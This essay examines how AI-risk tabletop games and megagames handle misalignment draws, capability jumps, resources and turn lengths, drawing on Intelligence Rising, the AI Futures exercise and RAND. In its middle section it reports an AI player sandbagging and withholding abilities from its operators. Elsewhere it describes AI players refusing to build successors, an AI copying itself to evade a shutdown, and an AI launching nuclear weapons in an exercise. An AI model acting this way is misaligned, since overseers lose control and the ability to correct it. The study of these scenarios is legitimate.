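The designer also has to decide whether enough research can make a system completely safe. Two more results would make every number on this die safe, unless the designer decided that a 10 always means disaster. Players can eliminate the risk in *Press Your Luck*, a board-game design that ends when computers take over the world. One player rolls a six-sided die and adds 3, and everybody loses if the total is higher than the exponent of the winning program's safety score. Players therefore always lose with an exponent of 3, lose half the time with 6, and never lose with 9.

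If the umpire rolls for misalignment at deployment, the AI is neither aligned nor misaligned until then, so an AI player has nothing to act on and safety tests have nothing to detect. To give the tests something to detect, the umpire could roll the die in secret at the start and compare the number with the team's safety results only at deployment. The team might then learn from a successful test that the number is above 5, and so know that three safety results won't be enough.

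### A new risk with every model

*A risk attached to each release* would suit a game about a longer race between companies. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes this for a successor to The Endgame. Each new model would earn its company money but might be dangerous. One model might find hundreds of unknown flaws in widely used security software, making it a useful tool that criminals could steal. Another might want to turn everyone into paperclips. Only the second model would be misaligned. It would help to keep the two dangers separate, since The Endgame's testers sometimes confused them.

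The designer has not settled who learns that a model is misaligned, or when. If the company finds out immediately, it can decide whether to confess. If only the AI players find out, the company may keep building its business around the model.

This mechanism makes the risk of misalignment grow with each release. If every release had a 10 per cent chance of producing a misaligned model (again an invented figure), a company that released five would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one. Releasing fewer models then becomes the obvious precaution, and each release appears to carry a separate risk. In reality, a company often builds a new model with the methods, and sometimes the outputs, of the last one, so one mistake could affect a whole series.

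In *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, the AI's players run a similar risk when they improve their character's abilities, such as hacking or understanding people. Some improvements might create a new AI with different goals, which the players would then have the problem of controlling.

### Leaving it to the umpire

Before Intelligence Rising had fixed rules for research, the facilitator decided how the technology turned out. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes free-form games in which the facilitator determined the outcomes of actions, sometimes using a random number generator. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in that game, several sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* that somebody had built AGI, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to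 75 per cent.

The players get conflicting estimates from people who may be wrong, which is probably closer to what a president would hear than the result of a die roll. The facilitator reveals any hidden facts about the world in the discussion after the game.

The weakness of letting the facilitator decide is that their beliefs about alignment fill every gap. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that results depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of the world, and tried to improve it by keeping up with research. But a well-informed facilitator can still be tempted to make the AI dangerous to add excitement, or safe to reward the players' hard work. Deciding at random prevents this only if the facilitator sets the odds before rolling.

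### The aligned AI that looked guilty

The Western AI that horrified its own side by underperforming was aligned, but the other players did not know this. Its player had told them each time that the AI was sandbagging, or deliberately performing worse than it could.

Their alarm was reasonable, since a misaligned AI has an obvious motive to hide what it can do. But sandbagging is evidence of misalignment only to the extent that misaligned systems do it more often than aligned ones, and this aligned AI also had a motive to do it. It apparently thought people would handle its abilities badly if they got access to all of them at once.

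This could not have happened in a game where the AI is always misaligned. Players would be right to distrust it every time, simply because the designer made it that way, and they would lose nothing by acting on their distrust. If the AI might be aligned, players can err either by trusting an enemy or by crippling an ally they need. If the Western players had shut down their AI, they might have faced China's without help.

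There also has to be a real chance that the AIs are misaligned, or trusting them would not be a gamble. Another player was struck after an exercise by how strongly people are drawn, at a certain point, to trust the AIs and accept that everyone is doomed if they turn out to be misaligned.

The sandbagging game also partly addresses the worry that everyone's day would be wasted if the AI drew "aligned". The players still had a crisis because they didn't know what the AI had drawn.

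It is harder to decide whether this AI should have been called aligned. It used its own judgement to withhold abilities its operators wanted, and they could not make it comply. That fits the usual definition of loss of control, even if the AI meant well. If the only instruction on a card is "aligned", the player has to choose between doing what is good for humanity, obeying the company and following the published spec. These can conflict, as they did in the game where an AI that followed its spec would not work for leaders it distrusted, so the designer should write on the card which comes first.

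### Arbitrary odds and missing causes

The most common objection to drawing an AI's goals at random will probably be that the odds are arbitrary. Adler argues that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave. This is a good reason to roll dice instead of writing one answer into the scenario, but it doesn't support any particular odds. A designer could use the same argument to justify giving an aligned AI one chance in ten or one in two, and these odds would leave players with very different impressions.

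Designers therefore can't use the share of sessions that end in disaster as an estimate of the danger. If eight of ten possible draws are misaligned and most games end badly, the result mainly reflects the designer's choice of draws. The games are more useful for learning what follows from a given goal, which requires staff to record the draw along with the ending. Kwa, for example, had played two AI Futures sessions. In the first, an unusually worried and competent US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent power, and the AIs won easily. The difference in the two countries' leverage may well explain the outcomes, as Kwa thought, but a careful comparison would also have to consider what the AI wanted each time.

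Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that Intelligence Rising's facilitators also helped design the game and so push its stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. Avin and colleagues told players in every debrief that the game assumed unusually fast progress, and they recorded players' disagreements with how facilitators had resolved actions. Facilitators could open the odds of misalignment to the same scrutiny by asking each player, before the debrief, to write down the odds they would have set. The group could then discuss which decisions those odds would have changed.

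A different complaint is that a single roll hides how misalignment arises. An AI gets its goals in training, through decisions about which behaviour to reward and how to check the results. In a game with a goal draw, the person running an AI company never makes these decisions, so they can't learn which one was the mistake. The safety check in Intelligence Rising restores some of the connection between players' decisions and the AI's goals. In the online game, the US team assigned all its researchers to coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. But whatever a team studies, one roll at the end still decides whether its AI is misaligned.

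In a cabinet exercise, it hardly matters that a random draw replaces decisions about training, because ministers don't train models and would lose time learning how. It matters much more if the players are AI developers, who could practise making those decisions. A designer could let their decisions change the draw. If a company rewards its model for finished work and skips the checks, the umpire adds two reward-hacking cards to the deck. If it pays for slower, more careful training, the umpire removes one of the power-seeking cards. The number of cards would still be a guess about how training works, but the developers would be well placed to challenge it.

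## How does a game decide when AI capabilities jump?

A company that trains its AI slowly and checks the results may get a safer model, but a rival may get a more powerful one first. Whether this happens in an exercise depends on the game's rules for capability jumps, when an AI becomes able to do something that upsets everyone's plans. In Intelligence Rising, teams work through a chart of technologies and roll dice. The AI Futures Project takes the dates of jumps from a forecast. In The Endgame, the umpire decided, and a designer who played it wants a successor to tie AI progress to chips, money and people.

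### A board of papers and products

Intelligence Rising uses a technology tree, which shows what a team has to discover before it can attempt something harder. The online version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe has two lanes. One covers AI that handles language and models the world. The other covers reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, and research at the top level can lead to AGI or comprehensive AI services.

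Each team divides its talent points, which represent its AI researchers, among the papers and products on the board. A finished paper adds new products to the board. Some products earn money, which can pay for more talent, and others add to the team's cyber power. In the online game in which Alphabet broke an international agreement, its player spent money on hiring early and then devoted a round to products to refill the budget.

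Teams speed up mainly by recruiting researchers, poaching them from competitors and choosing projects that make later research faster. They slow each other down with sabotage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe China blockading Taiwan, which slows American teams' research by cutting off their supply of chips. In their games, such disruptions delay AI but never stop it.

Teams can steal results by hacking or by bribing a rival's staff. A theft in the last turn may let one bloc catch up with another that expected to win. Publishing a top-level breakthrough can have the same effect, because several teams can then build on it at once. Theft and publication help explain why more than one team often reaches radically transformative AI on the final turn.

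Capabilities on the board also have to advance when no team is working on them. In the Alphabet game, the players spent about six years of game time negotiating a halt to most capabilities research, and the American team believed this would stop the board from changing. The facilitator then explained that companies without players, such as OpenAI and Sony, would continue their research. Alphabet and Tencent used their influence to persuade such companies to stop, but some carried on. Alphabet's player began to worry that one of them would get there first, which was part of the reason for breaking the agreement.

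The designer's rule for these outside companies therefore strongly affects whether treaties work. If the companies ignore every agreement, the players have little reason to sign one. If the companies stop as soon as the players ask, the players miss the hardest part of the negotiation.

### Five dice and one

The odds in this example are invented. A lab rolls one six-sided die for each point of talent it assigns to a breakthrough, and succeeds if any die shows a 5 or 6. Each die fails two times in three, so *n* dice all fail with probability (2/3)ⁿ, and the lab succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. The last column gives the average wait for a breakthrough if the lab tries every turn and a turn lasts two years.

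| Talent on the project | Chance of a breakthrough this turn | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 2.3 years |
| 4 | 80% | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 56% | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 33% | 6.0 years |

Destroying one point of talent in a lab with five lowers the chance of a jump only from 87 to 80 per cent, and the attack may start a war. Destroying four points lowers the chance to 33 per cent and adds almost four years to the average wait. Players who understand the table will either leave a rival's lab alone or attack it very hard, which may not be the lesson the designer intended.

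Alphabet had openly researched human-level decision-making, which its player wrongly thought was enough to produce AGI. Before Alphabet could take the one remaining step, China attacked its headquarters with conventional forces and its servers with cyber power. Alphabet had only one talent left to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. With the invented odds, one die fails 67 per cent of the time and five dice fail 13 per cent of the time, so the attack explains the failure better than bad luck does, although the players would mostly remember the bad roll.

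Under this rule, one point of talent used for five turns has the same 87 per cent chance of success as five points used for one turn. The attack therefore only delays a jump. If China had withdrawn afterwards, Alphabet or somebody else would probably have succeeded later.

The same arithmetic applies to companies that no player controls. If these companies together roll two dice a turn while the players negotiate for three turns, they have a 91 per cent chance of the breakthrough that the treaty was supposed to prevent. If early diplomacy cuts this to one die a turn, the chance falls to 70 per cent. A designer who doesn't work out these odds may build a game in which a treaty among the players almost always comes too late.

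### A calendar from a forecast

Adler explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the AI's capabilities in the AI Futures Project's exercise follow the schedule in *AI 2027*. According to the project's *About Us*, play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. China has already stolen the model and runs its own copy.

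The project chose this moment because it was the last in the scenario that seemed anything like a robust prediction. The project expects governments to consider extreme moves only after this point. Most sessions continue until somebody develops superintelligence.

A calendar of capability jumps is easy to run because the umpire doesn't have to roll dice or keep accounts. Companies and countries without players need no special rule, because the forecast already includes their progress. Players can still steal models, but hiring better researchers doesn't bring the next breakthrough closer unless the umpire decides it does.

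Players can interrupt the calendar by doing something drastic. The US government did this by leading an international pause, and the AI players did it by refusing to build their successors. In another session, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. The forecast therefore seems to be the default, and the umpire has to judge how much each interruption changes it.

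Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, uses the forecast as the default course of events in a game inspired by *AI 2027*. Players receive a list of events that starts with China stealing a model in early 2027. By late 2027, AI systems are making a year's progress every week. Under the rules, the players' actions will change this course.

A less obvious drawback of a calendar is that anyone who has read the scenario knows roughly when the next jump is due. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all beings that can feel, adapted the AI Futures exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who played it in Warsaw in September 2025. During the game, animal-rights advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a large AI company, and it worked briefly. After the second of four rounds, the players learned that American companies had built AGI.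 This made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

Players who expected AGI after the second round would have known how long the strikers' leverage would last, but real employees would not. A designer can hide the date by secretly rolling a die before the game and moving the jump a round earlier or later based on the result.

### Chips, people and money

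In The Endgame, a team playing OpenAI could release a new model just by saying so. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes that a successor game limit such moves with five resources: capital, talent, compute, fabrication (the ability to make chips) and infrastructure, which keeps the factories and computers running.

A lab would need a lot of compute to train a new model and a little to keep its existing ones running. It would also need talent, at least at first. The new model would earn capital, which the lab could spend on more of the other resources. Chip factories would take a lot of talent, capital and time to build, and their starting locations would be fixed, so losing one would be devastating.

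Players could speed up AI progress by investing, and slow it by blocking chip sales or bombing a factory. Theft would be more interesting than it is with dice, because a country that steals a model saves the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it. A thief with few data centres would therefore gain much less than one with many.

A resource model should count existing chips separately from the chips that factories make each month. In the AI Futures session with the missile strikes, the players noticed that Taiwan had suddenly become more important, and a rule that counted only "compute" would not have shown why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan makes three more each month, or 3 per cent of the stock. If missiles destroy 60 units, a month's production equals 7.5 per cent of what is left, and the world needs 20 months to replace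 its losses.

The designer suspects that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would be dull to play, and suggests it might have to be a faction without players. The staff would then decide how many chips it makes and who gets them, which could matter more in this game than anything OpenAI does.

The bookkeeping would also be heavy. The designer lists 12 states and companies that might take part, so tracking five resources for each would mean updating 60 numbers every round. The designer also wants investors who buy stakes in the companies, which would add more. A shorter exercise could track only compute and money, but it could not represent researchers who resign or defect.

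Any resource model includes an assumption about what limits AI progress, and that assumption can become outdated. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues were designing Intelligence Rising in 2019, they saw talent as the scarce resource because researchers wanted to join the leading lab, DeepMind. They later saw compute as a dominant factor. A game that modeled only talent would have taught players to compete for the wrong resource.

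### The umpire announces it

The free-form version of Intelligence Rising had no technology tree, and CSER notes that play typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged. In a game like this, a team with a good plan can speed up its research, slow a rival through regulation or steal a model using a spy. The umpire decides how much each plan achieves and controls the companies that nobody plays.

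An umpire can handle moves the rules don't cover. If the United States offers every Chinese AI researcher a passport, for example, a technology tree has no entry for that, but a well-informed umpire can estimate how many would come and what their old labs would lose. But players can't plan when they don't know what the umpire will allow. Testers of The Endgame found it hard to know, for instance, whether a team could build chip factories in Texas and still do something else in the same round.

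In the structured version of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator still has some control over when capabilities jump, and can introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery made outside the teams. This can rescue a session in which every lab has failed its rolls and only an hour remains. It can also end a successful pause that the players spent half the afternoon negotiating. A facilitator could avoid this by deciding before the game when an outside discovery may happen.

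Robot Insurgency starts after the dangerous AI has been created, so Smith and colleagues did not need to decide when capabilities would jump. This suits an exercise about what a cabinet does afterwards, but players cannot learn from it whether anyone could have prevented the jump.

### AI that does the research

A game about a takeoff needs a rule for how AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. In Intelligence Rising, companies favour projects that raise their research capacity, so an early lead can grow. *AI 2027* represents this feedback as a multiplier on research speed, which rises from 1.5 to 3, and then to 4 with 200,000 copies of a third model.

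At those speeds, a year's worth of ordinary progress takes eight months, then four, then three. If the company replaces each model after a year's worth of progress, it does three years of research in 15 months. A rival that starts six months late falls further behind in research every month until it gets similar models, and the rules should give it some way to get them, such as theft.

The AI Futures Project has since developed another way to track the feedback. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simplest version of the model assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today and a doubling time of five months.

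A designer could print this on a card. With five-month turns, the uplift would rise from 2 to 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33. Kokotajlo thinks that at an uplift of about 20, the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Players would reach that point during the fifth turn.

The wait depends heavily on the starting numbers. Kokotajlo's estimates imply about 21 months. In an April 2026 survey, employees of the AI company Anthropic put their own uplift at 4, and the project calculates a doubling time of about three and a half months from such surveys, although it suspects that the employees overestimate. Those figures imply nine months. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought understated the effect. An uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of five months would imply 33 months. A government might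 pass a law in that time, but might manage only an emergency order in nine months.

Even when AI speeds up programming, researchers who find a better method still have to train a new model to use it. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its takeoff model in 2026, the simulated takeoff became somewhat slower. In a game, a company that loses half its data centres should therefore wait longer for its next AI model, even if its AI programmers are as fast as before.

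*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes tiers of ability for the AI players that are meant to snowball. It gives no arithmetic, but a simple invented rule would produce this effect. Each turn, the AI earns as many points as the number of its tier. When it has at least three points, it moves up a tier and starts again from zero. It spends three turns at tier 1, two at tier 2 and one at each tier after that, so it reaches tier 6, where it is nearly unstoppable, after eight turns.

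Suppose the human players agree to close some data centres, and the AI loses one point a turn as a result. If they do this while the AI is at tier 1, it never advances. At tiers 2 and 3, it needs one extra turn for each tier. From tier 4 onwards, the closures have no effect, because the AI still earns enough to move up every turn. Because the AI's tier would be private, the players could keep the data centres closed without knowing that this no longer slows the AI.

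### Dates from 2025

The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed projected in *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025. At 75 per cent, companies would have an automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, by mid-2027. At 60 per cent, Kokotajlo expects it in early 2028.

Forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), from a company that supplied forecasts for the original scenario, shows that three of its contributors moved their median dates for a superhuman coder later during 2025. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then moved theirs earlier in the first months of 2026. Forecasters' own estimates can also differ from their models' results. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the *AI 2027* timelines model put it at December 2028. Brendan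 Halstead, who worked on the 2026 update, gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. On that estimate, there is a 20 per cent chance that the event at the start of the exercise is more than eight years away.

The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published new dates for the exercise. In March 2026, its description still had play starting in April 2027 with a superhuman coder. The project has run variants with different governments in charge, and individual facilitators may well have adjusted the dates. Its newest scenario, *AI 2040*, uses a later date. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

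An out-of-date start date may not do much harm. If the first card said January 2029 instead of April 2027, the staff would have to change the president and the number of chips, but the players would face much the same choices. The time between the superhuman coder and superintelligence matters more, because the players have only that time to act. In the session that began about nine months before superintelligence, Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, but there was little time for anyone to act. The project's 2026 changes make very fast takeoffs less likely. If those changes are right, an exercise that still uses the 2025 pace probably gives its players too little time.

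A session that unfolds like *AI 2027* also does little to confirm the scenario's forecast, because some of the story came out of the same kind of tabletop game, and a player who has read it may repeat it from memory. FutureSearch's separate forecasts give the dates for technical progress some independent support, but the account of how governments behave has less.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They then report that in most games companies advance faster than governments can plan. The players may really be slow, but how far behind this leaves them depends on a pace that the designers set.

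### Pointless pauses and lucky breakthroughs

If AI capabilities jump on fixed dates whatever the players do, the players will learn that negotiating a pause is pointless. Designers can easily make this mistake when they use the 2026 forecasts, because the AI Futures Project now states that these assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts describe what happens if nobody intervenes, so their dates no longer apply once the players agree to a treaty that slows AI development.

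The project's own work suggests that a pause can matter. Its preferred plan depends on one, and the humans won the session in which they achieved one. The players in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* lost despite their shutdown, which came too late. Players can learn that lesson about timing only if an earlier shutdown would have worked.

The best remedy is to write the effect of a pause into the rules before play begins. For example, if both the United States and China stop large training runs, the rules could stop their companies' calendar and let everyone else's continue at half speed. Half speed is a guess, but players can see it and object to it. The project's latest model can also estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, so a facilitator could look up a delay instead of inventing one during the game.

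Dice have the opposite fault of leaving too much to luck. A team may prepare well for three turns, roll badly and conclude that AI research is a lottery. Another may put one researcher on a very hard problem and solve it on the first roll. A designer can reduce the luck without removing it by requiring several successes and letting a lab keep those it has already rolled. Suppose a breakthrough takes five successes, at the invented odds used earlier of one in three per die. A lab with five dice would need a little over three turns on average, and would finish in its first turn one time in 243. Under the old rule, which required only one success, a lab with one die also waits three turns on average, but it finishes in its first turn one time in three.

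Actions that fail their rolls can also bring lasting benefits. In the Alphabet game, China's cyber operations failed their rolls in the first two rounds, but the resources China had put into them still brought recurring benefits that grew into a decisive advantage. Players could see that the effort had worked, and rivals could have noticed the advantage growing.

Some luck in the timing is worth keeping, because nobody knows when the next breakthrough will come, and players who know the date will plan better than real leaders could. A fixed calendar does little harm in a game about what to do after the jump, but in a game about whether to pause, it removes the decision that the players came to practise. A designer could use the forecast as the default schedule, shift each jump by a secret roll, and explain before the first turn how pauses affect the schedule.

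## How is a fast AI takeoff fitted into a few hours of play?

Designers fit a schedule of capability jumps, whether from dice or a forecast, into an afternoon by choosing how much simulated time each turn covers. A week passes between RAND's two turns, each of Adler's half-hour rounds covers a few months, and a turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years. One group has adapted Intelligence Rising into a game of five rounds that each cover three years.

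The period a game covers partly reflects the designer's assumptions about how quickly AI will bring change. Avin and colleagues note that AI researchers disagree about how long AI's long-term effects will take to arrive. A game that covers fifteen years leaves room for slow or sudden change, but a designer who chooses only nine months has already assumed that the change will be fast.

### Three hours of play

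Suppose a session lasts five hours, a little longer than the average Intelligence Rising game (Gruetzemacher and colleagues count almost 200 hours of play across 43 games). If the briefing and debrief take 45 minutes each and breaks take half an hour, three hours remain for play.

The table applies each game's time scale to those three hours. It assumes that every team makes two decisions a turn, the limit on policy moves in Intelligence Rising. It also assumes three-month rounds for the AI Futures exercise, 36-minute turns for Intelligence Rising and the adapted game, and one-hour turns for RAND, whose real sessions stop after two turns.

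| Time scale | Turns in three hours | Game time covered | Decisions per team per game month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures exercise: three months a turn | 6 | 18 months | 0.67 |
| Intelligence Rising: two years a turn | 5 | 10 years | 0.08 |
| Adapted game: three years a turn | 5 | 15 years | 0.06 |
| RAND: turns a week apart | 3 | 2 weeks | about 9 |

At these rates, a president makes a decision every six weeks in the AI Futures exercise and one a year in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the limit of two moves created an attention economy. A government that uses one move on a treaty and the other on its chip industry can do nothing else for two years. The limit reflects fairly well how few big projects a leader can push through at once, but it reflects responses to surprises poorly, because a real government that learned of a rival's breakthrough would not have to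 wait until its next turn to respond.

RAND's players act out a meeting, so an hour of play represents roughly an hour in the scenario, and the rest of the week passes between turns. That probably explains some of the format's appeal to officials, who spend much of their time in such meetings. But the format is too slow to cover a whole takeoff, since nine months of weekly one-hour meetings would take 39 hours to play.

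Turns that represent long periods compress conversation more than almost anything else in the game. If a half-hour round represents three months, each minute represents three days. A five-minute talk between two heads of state takes up a sixth of the round, and each might manage three such talks before it ends. Real heads of state and their staffs could hold hundreds of conversations in three months. When two players fail to reach a deal, the designer should therefore ask whether their interests conflicted or they ran out of time.

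Long turns also mean fewer events for each month of the story. In the adapted game, the staff open each round with five to eight events that follow from the players' earlier moves. Over three years, that is one event every four and a half to seven months. This may be enough for the first few years of the story, but not for the end if AI research is moving many times faster by then.

### More progress in every month

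As AI speeds up research, each month brings more new technology than the last. Contrary Research sets a pace of a year's progress every week for late 2027. At that pace, a three-month round would contain 13 years of progress, and the players would get the same half hour for it as for the opening round.

In this invented example, AI research runs at twice its ordinary speed for the first six months of the game, four times for the next three months, and eight times for the next month and a half. The speed keeps doubling after each year's worth of ordinary progress. The game ends after six of these stages, which together take just under a year. The designer could make each stage one round, so that each round covers less time but the same amount of progress, or use six rounds of about two months each.

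| Round | Research speed in shrinking rounds | Length of shrinking round | Progress in shrinking round | Progress in equal round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 1½ months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 16 times | 23 days | 12 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 11 days | 12 months | 11 months |
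| 6 | 64 times | 6 days | 12 months | 41 months |

With equal rounds, more than half of the progress happens in the last half hour. For three rounds little seems to change, and players may reasonably conclude they have plenty of time. Then the umpire has to describe more than three years of progress in the few minutes usually set aside for news, and the players get one chance to respond. Someone who has only read about exponential growth might learn a good deal from this, but nobody gets to practise for the fastest period, because it is over in a single turn.

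Rounds that cover less and less time spread that period over several turns, and the players can see the acceleration in the dates on the board. This also puts the humans at a disadvantage. Half of the game's calendar passes in the first round, while newcomers are still learning the rules. The last three rounds together cover about 40 days, too little time for a government to start and finish much. The players have more time to think about each day than real leaders would, but fewer of their decisions can take effect before the game ends.

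A designer can soften this by running a practice round or by splitting the first six months in two. It also helps to calculate the length of each round from the speed of research instead of printing it in advance. In the example, a round lasts 12 months divided by the research speed. If the players agree in round three to shut down enough computing power to halve this speed, research in round four runs at 8 times instead of 16, and the round lasts a month and a half instead of 23 days. The players can then see how much extra time the treaty has given slower measures to work.

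### Slow laws and fast software

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* criticises The Endgame for expecting every faction to take the same types of action in the same amount of time. The criticism concerns investors and the public as much as AI, but it matters most in a takeoff, because some actions get faster and others don't. An AI system might copy itself in an hour, while a parliament needs weeks or months to pass a law and a chip factory takes years to build.

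The next table uses the shrinking rounds above, with invented durations. It shows the last round in which the players can begin each measure and have it take effect before the game ends, if they begin at the start of the round.

| Measure | Time needed | Last round to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Order to one company | 1 week | 5 |
| Emergency law | 1 month | 4 |
| Ordinary law | 4 months | 2 |
| Treaty with inspectors | 8 months | 1 |
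| Chip factory | 3 years | Too late from the start |

Players who spend the first hour waiting for proof that the AI is dangerous lose the chance to pass either a treaty or an ordinary law. They might not notice until they try to pass one, because they still have two hours of play left.

This only works if the umpire gives every measure a completion date on the game's calendar. It is simpler to let each move take effect at the end of its turn, but the results are absurd when turns are very short or very long. A legislature could draft, debate and pass a law within a six-day turn, while an order that a president could sign in an afternoon would take two years in a two-year turn.

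A designer also cannot use the length of a negotiation in a game as evidence of how long a real one would take. The six years of talks in the Alphabet game took three turns, and three turns of the AI Futures exercise would have covered about nine months, but the players could have said exactly the same things in both.

Long turns do bring in slow events that games covering a shorter period leave out. In the same online game, an American presidential election fell in the middle of the crisis, and public anger over the broken agreement helped decide the election. Players in a game that covers nine months may never face one.

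The rules can also let the AI act more often than the human players. The simplest way is to give the AI player more moves as research speeds up, perhaps one in the first round and six in the last. If the umpire needs two minutes to rule on each move, those six moves take 12 minutes of a 30-minute round, while the human players mostly sit and listen. Cutting the human players' moves instead would save the umpire's time, but it would leave a dozen people with even less to do.

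Conditional orders are easier to run. Before the round starts, the AI player writes down a few instructions, such as "if the company orders a shutdown, send a copy to the data centre in Norway". If that happens, the umpire carries out the instruction before the humans can make another move. This gives the other players a fair impression of a faster opponent without requiring the AI player to think quickly. But the orders cover only events that the player foresaw. For other events, the designer could let the AI player interrupt once per round, while the humans have to wait until the round ends.

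A fast takeoff should not speed up everything the AI does. An AI can write software or send messages far faster than people can, but to get more chips it has to wait for a factory to be built. People who expect a very fast takeoff often argue that a superintelligence would find ways to build factories much more quickly, and people who doubt it reply that the need for concrete, machinery and skilled workers would still slow construction. The designer has to decide how long a factory takes to build. If it still takes three years, an AI that escapes in round four of this example depends on people for the rest of the game and has a reason to bargain with them.

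### Choosing the first day

RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead. Smith and colleagues explain that, because AI is improving so fast, they wanted to explore what a crisis might look like soon. They tell players to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are much the same as today, unless the scenario includes a change. This avoids a long briefing, because officials can rely on what they already know about their agencies and allies. It also makes the exercise easy to update, since staff can move the date forward for each new group.

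Starting so close to the disaster leaves out the years in which someone might have prevented it. Some RAND groups make up for this by backcasting, or discussing what people could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. This takes far less time than playing through those years, but participants don't have to pay for the measures they suggest or persuade a rival to accept them.

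In Kwa's session, China had nine months to obtain a pause before superintelligence, which was only three turns if each turn lasted three months. It had far less computing power than the United States, and partners such as Brazil would not support its proposal because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. Kwa blamed China's failure on this lack of leverage, but Kokotajlo wanted to see whether China could win by pressing harder for a deal early.

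A late start makes it hard to tell which of them is right. In three turns, players can make a bold offer but can't build the chip factories or alliances that might make it attractive. If the same game were run from an earlier date and China still lost after an extra year or two of preparation, Kwa's explanation would look much stronger.

Starting the game a year earlier adds only half an hour of play if a single round covers the whole year. This would extend Kwa's timeline from nine months to 21. Players could use the extra year for measures that take a long time to work, such as training inspectors or stockpiling chips. The main drawback is that the AI player would have little to do during that year. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests that an autonomous superintelligence would not be realistic in a game that starts in early 2027. The AI player could play a lab's safety team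 or a minor government in the opening round.

### Pressure from the crisis and pressure from the clock

A real takeoff would put people under pressure, so players should feel some too. But some of the pressure in any game comes from the facilitator's need to finish on schedule. Converting minutes of play into game time is a rough way to tell the two kinds of pressure apart.

When Alphabet broke the agreement in the online game, one of the two people playing the United States had about two minutes to respond. The American team had already used both of its moves for the turn, and this player did not think of sending in the military until afterwards. The player came away with a new sense of how a few desperate minutes might destroy everyone. If 36 minutes represent two years, though, two minutes represent about 40 days, in which a real president could phone the head of the company, send in regulators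 and go to court. Some real crises may be decided in two minutes, but this one was mainly because of the game's rules and clock.

Time pressure had already affected that game once. The American player had asked for an amended draft of the agreement and had to sign it immediately to complete it that round. The American player did not notice that China's player had left out a line under which China would accept a ban on hacking and give up a point of cyber power. China kept building up its cyber power and later used it against Alphabet. Diplomats with a week would have compared the two drafts. The game master was also rushed, and wrote afterwards that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep its research secret, but the move had come as a surprise.

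In Red Horizon, an exercise for senior leaders in government, the military and industry, one crisis ran in real time. According to *Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, a software crash during the 2018 exercise left the AI software in charge of the American team's forces. The AI's goal was to win, so it prepared to launch the whole American nuclear arsenal at Russia and China. A clock on the screen counted down from 50 seconds. Nobody could recall a missile after launch, so a staff member cancelled the launches by hand, system by system, and finished with about five seconds left.

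The crisis ran in real time, so the players' fear came from the scenario. The difficulty of the task did not, because it depended on how quickly one person could use a mouse. The other Americans had time to ask how to shut the system down, whether the Russians and Chinese could see the launch, and how to signal that it was a mistake, but no time to agree on any answers.

A countdown is therefore a bad way to study how a group makes decisions, but it can test whether the group's earlier decisions were right. In a loss-of-control exercise, the players could spend one round deciding who may cut the power to a data centre and how to reach that person at night. A later round could give them 60 seconds to reach that person and have the power cut. The countdown need not interrupt every team. In Red Horizon, the Chinese, Russian and NATO teams kept negotiating as usual and heard about the near-launch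 only at the final debrief.

When a turn represents months or years, the designer should try to remove time pressure that comes only from the game session. Each team could be allowed to stop the clock once, for five minutes, when another team does something irreversible. With four teams, this could add 20 minutes, more than half a turn of Intelligence Rising. Letting a team respond to a surprise by borrowing a move from its next turn would take less time. The American player still might not have thought of the military in two minutes, but would have known that a response was possible.

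Players also take more risks when they know which turn is the last, because they won't have to play through the consequences. A designer can hide which turn that is. In a game with room for seven rounds, the umpire could roll a die after the fifth and again after the sixth, and stop the game on a 1 or 2. A team saving a reckless move for the final turn would then have to allow for another turn after it.

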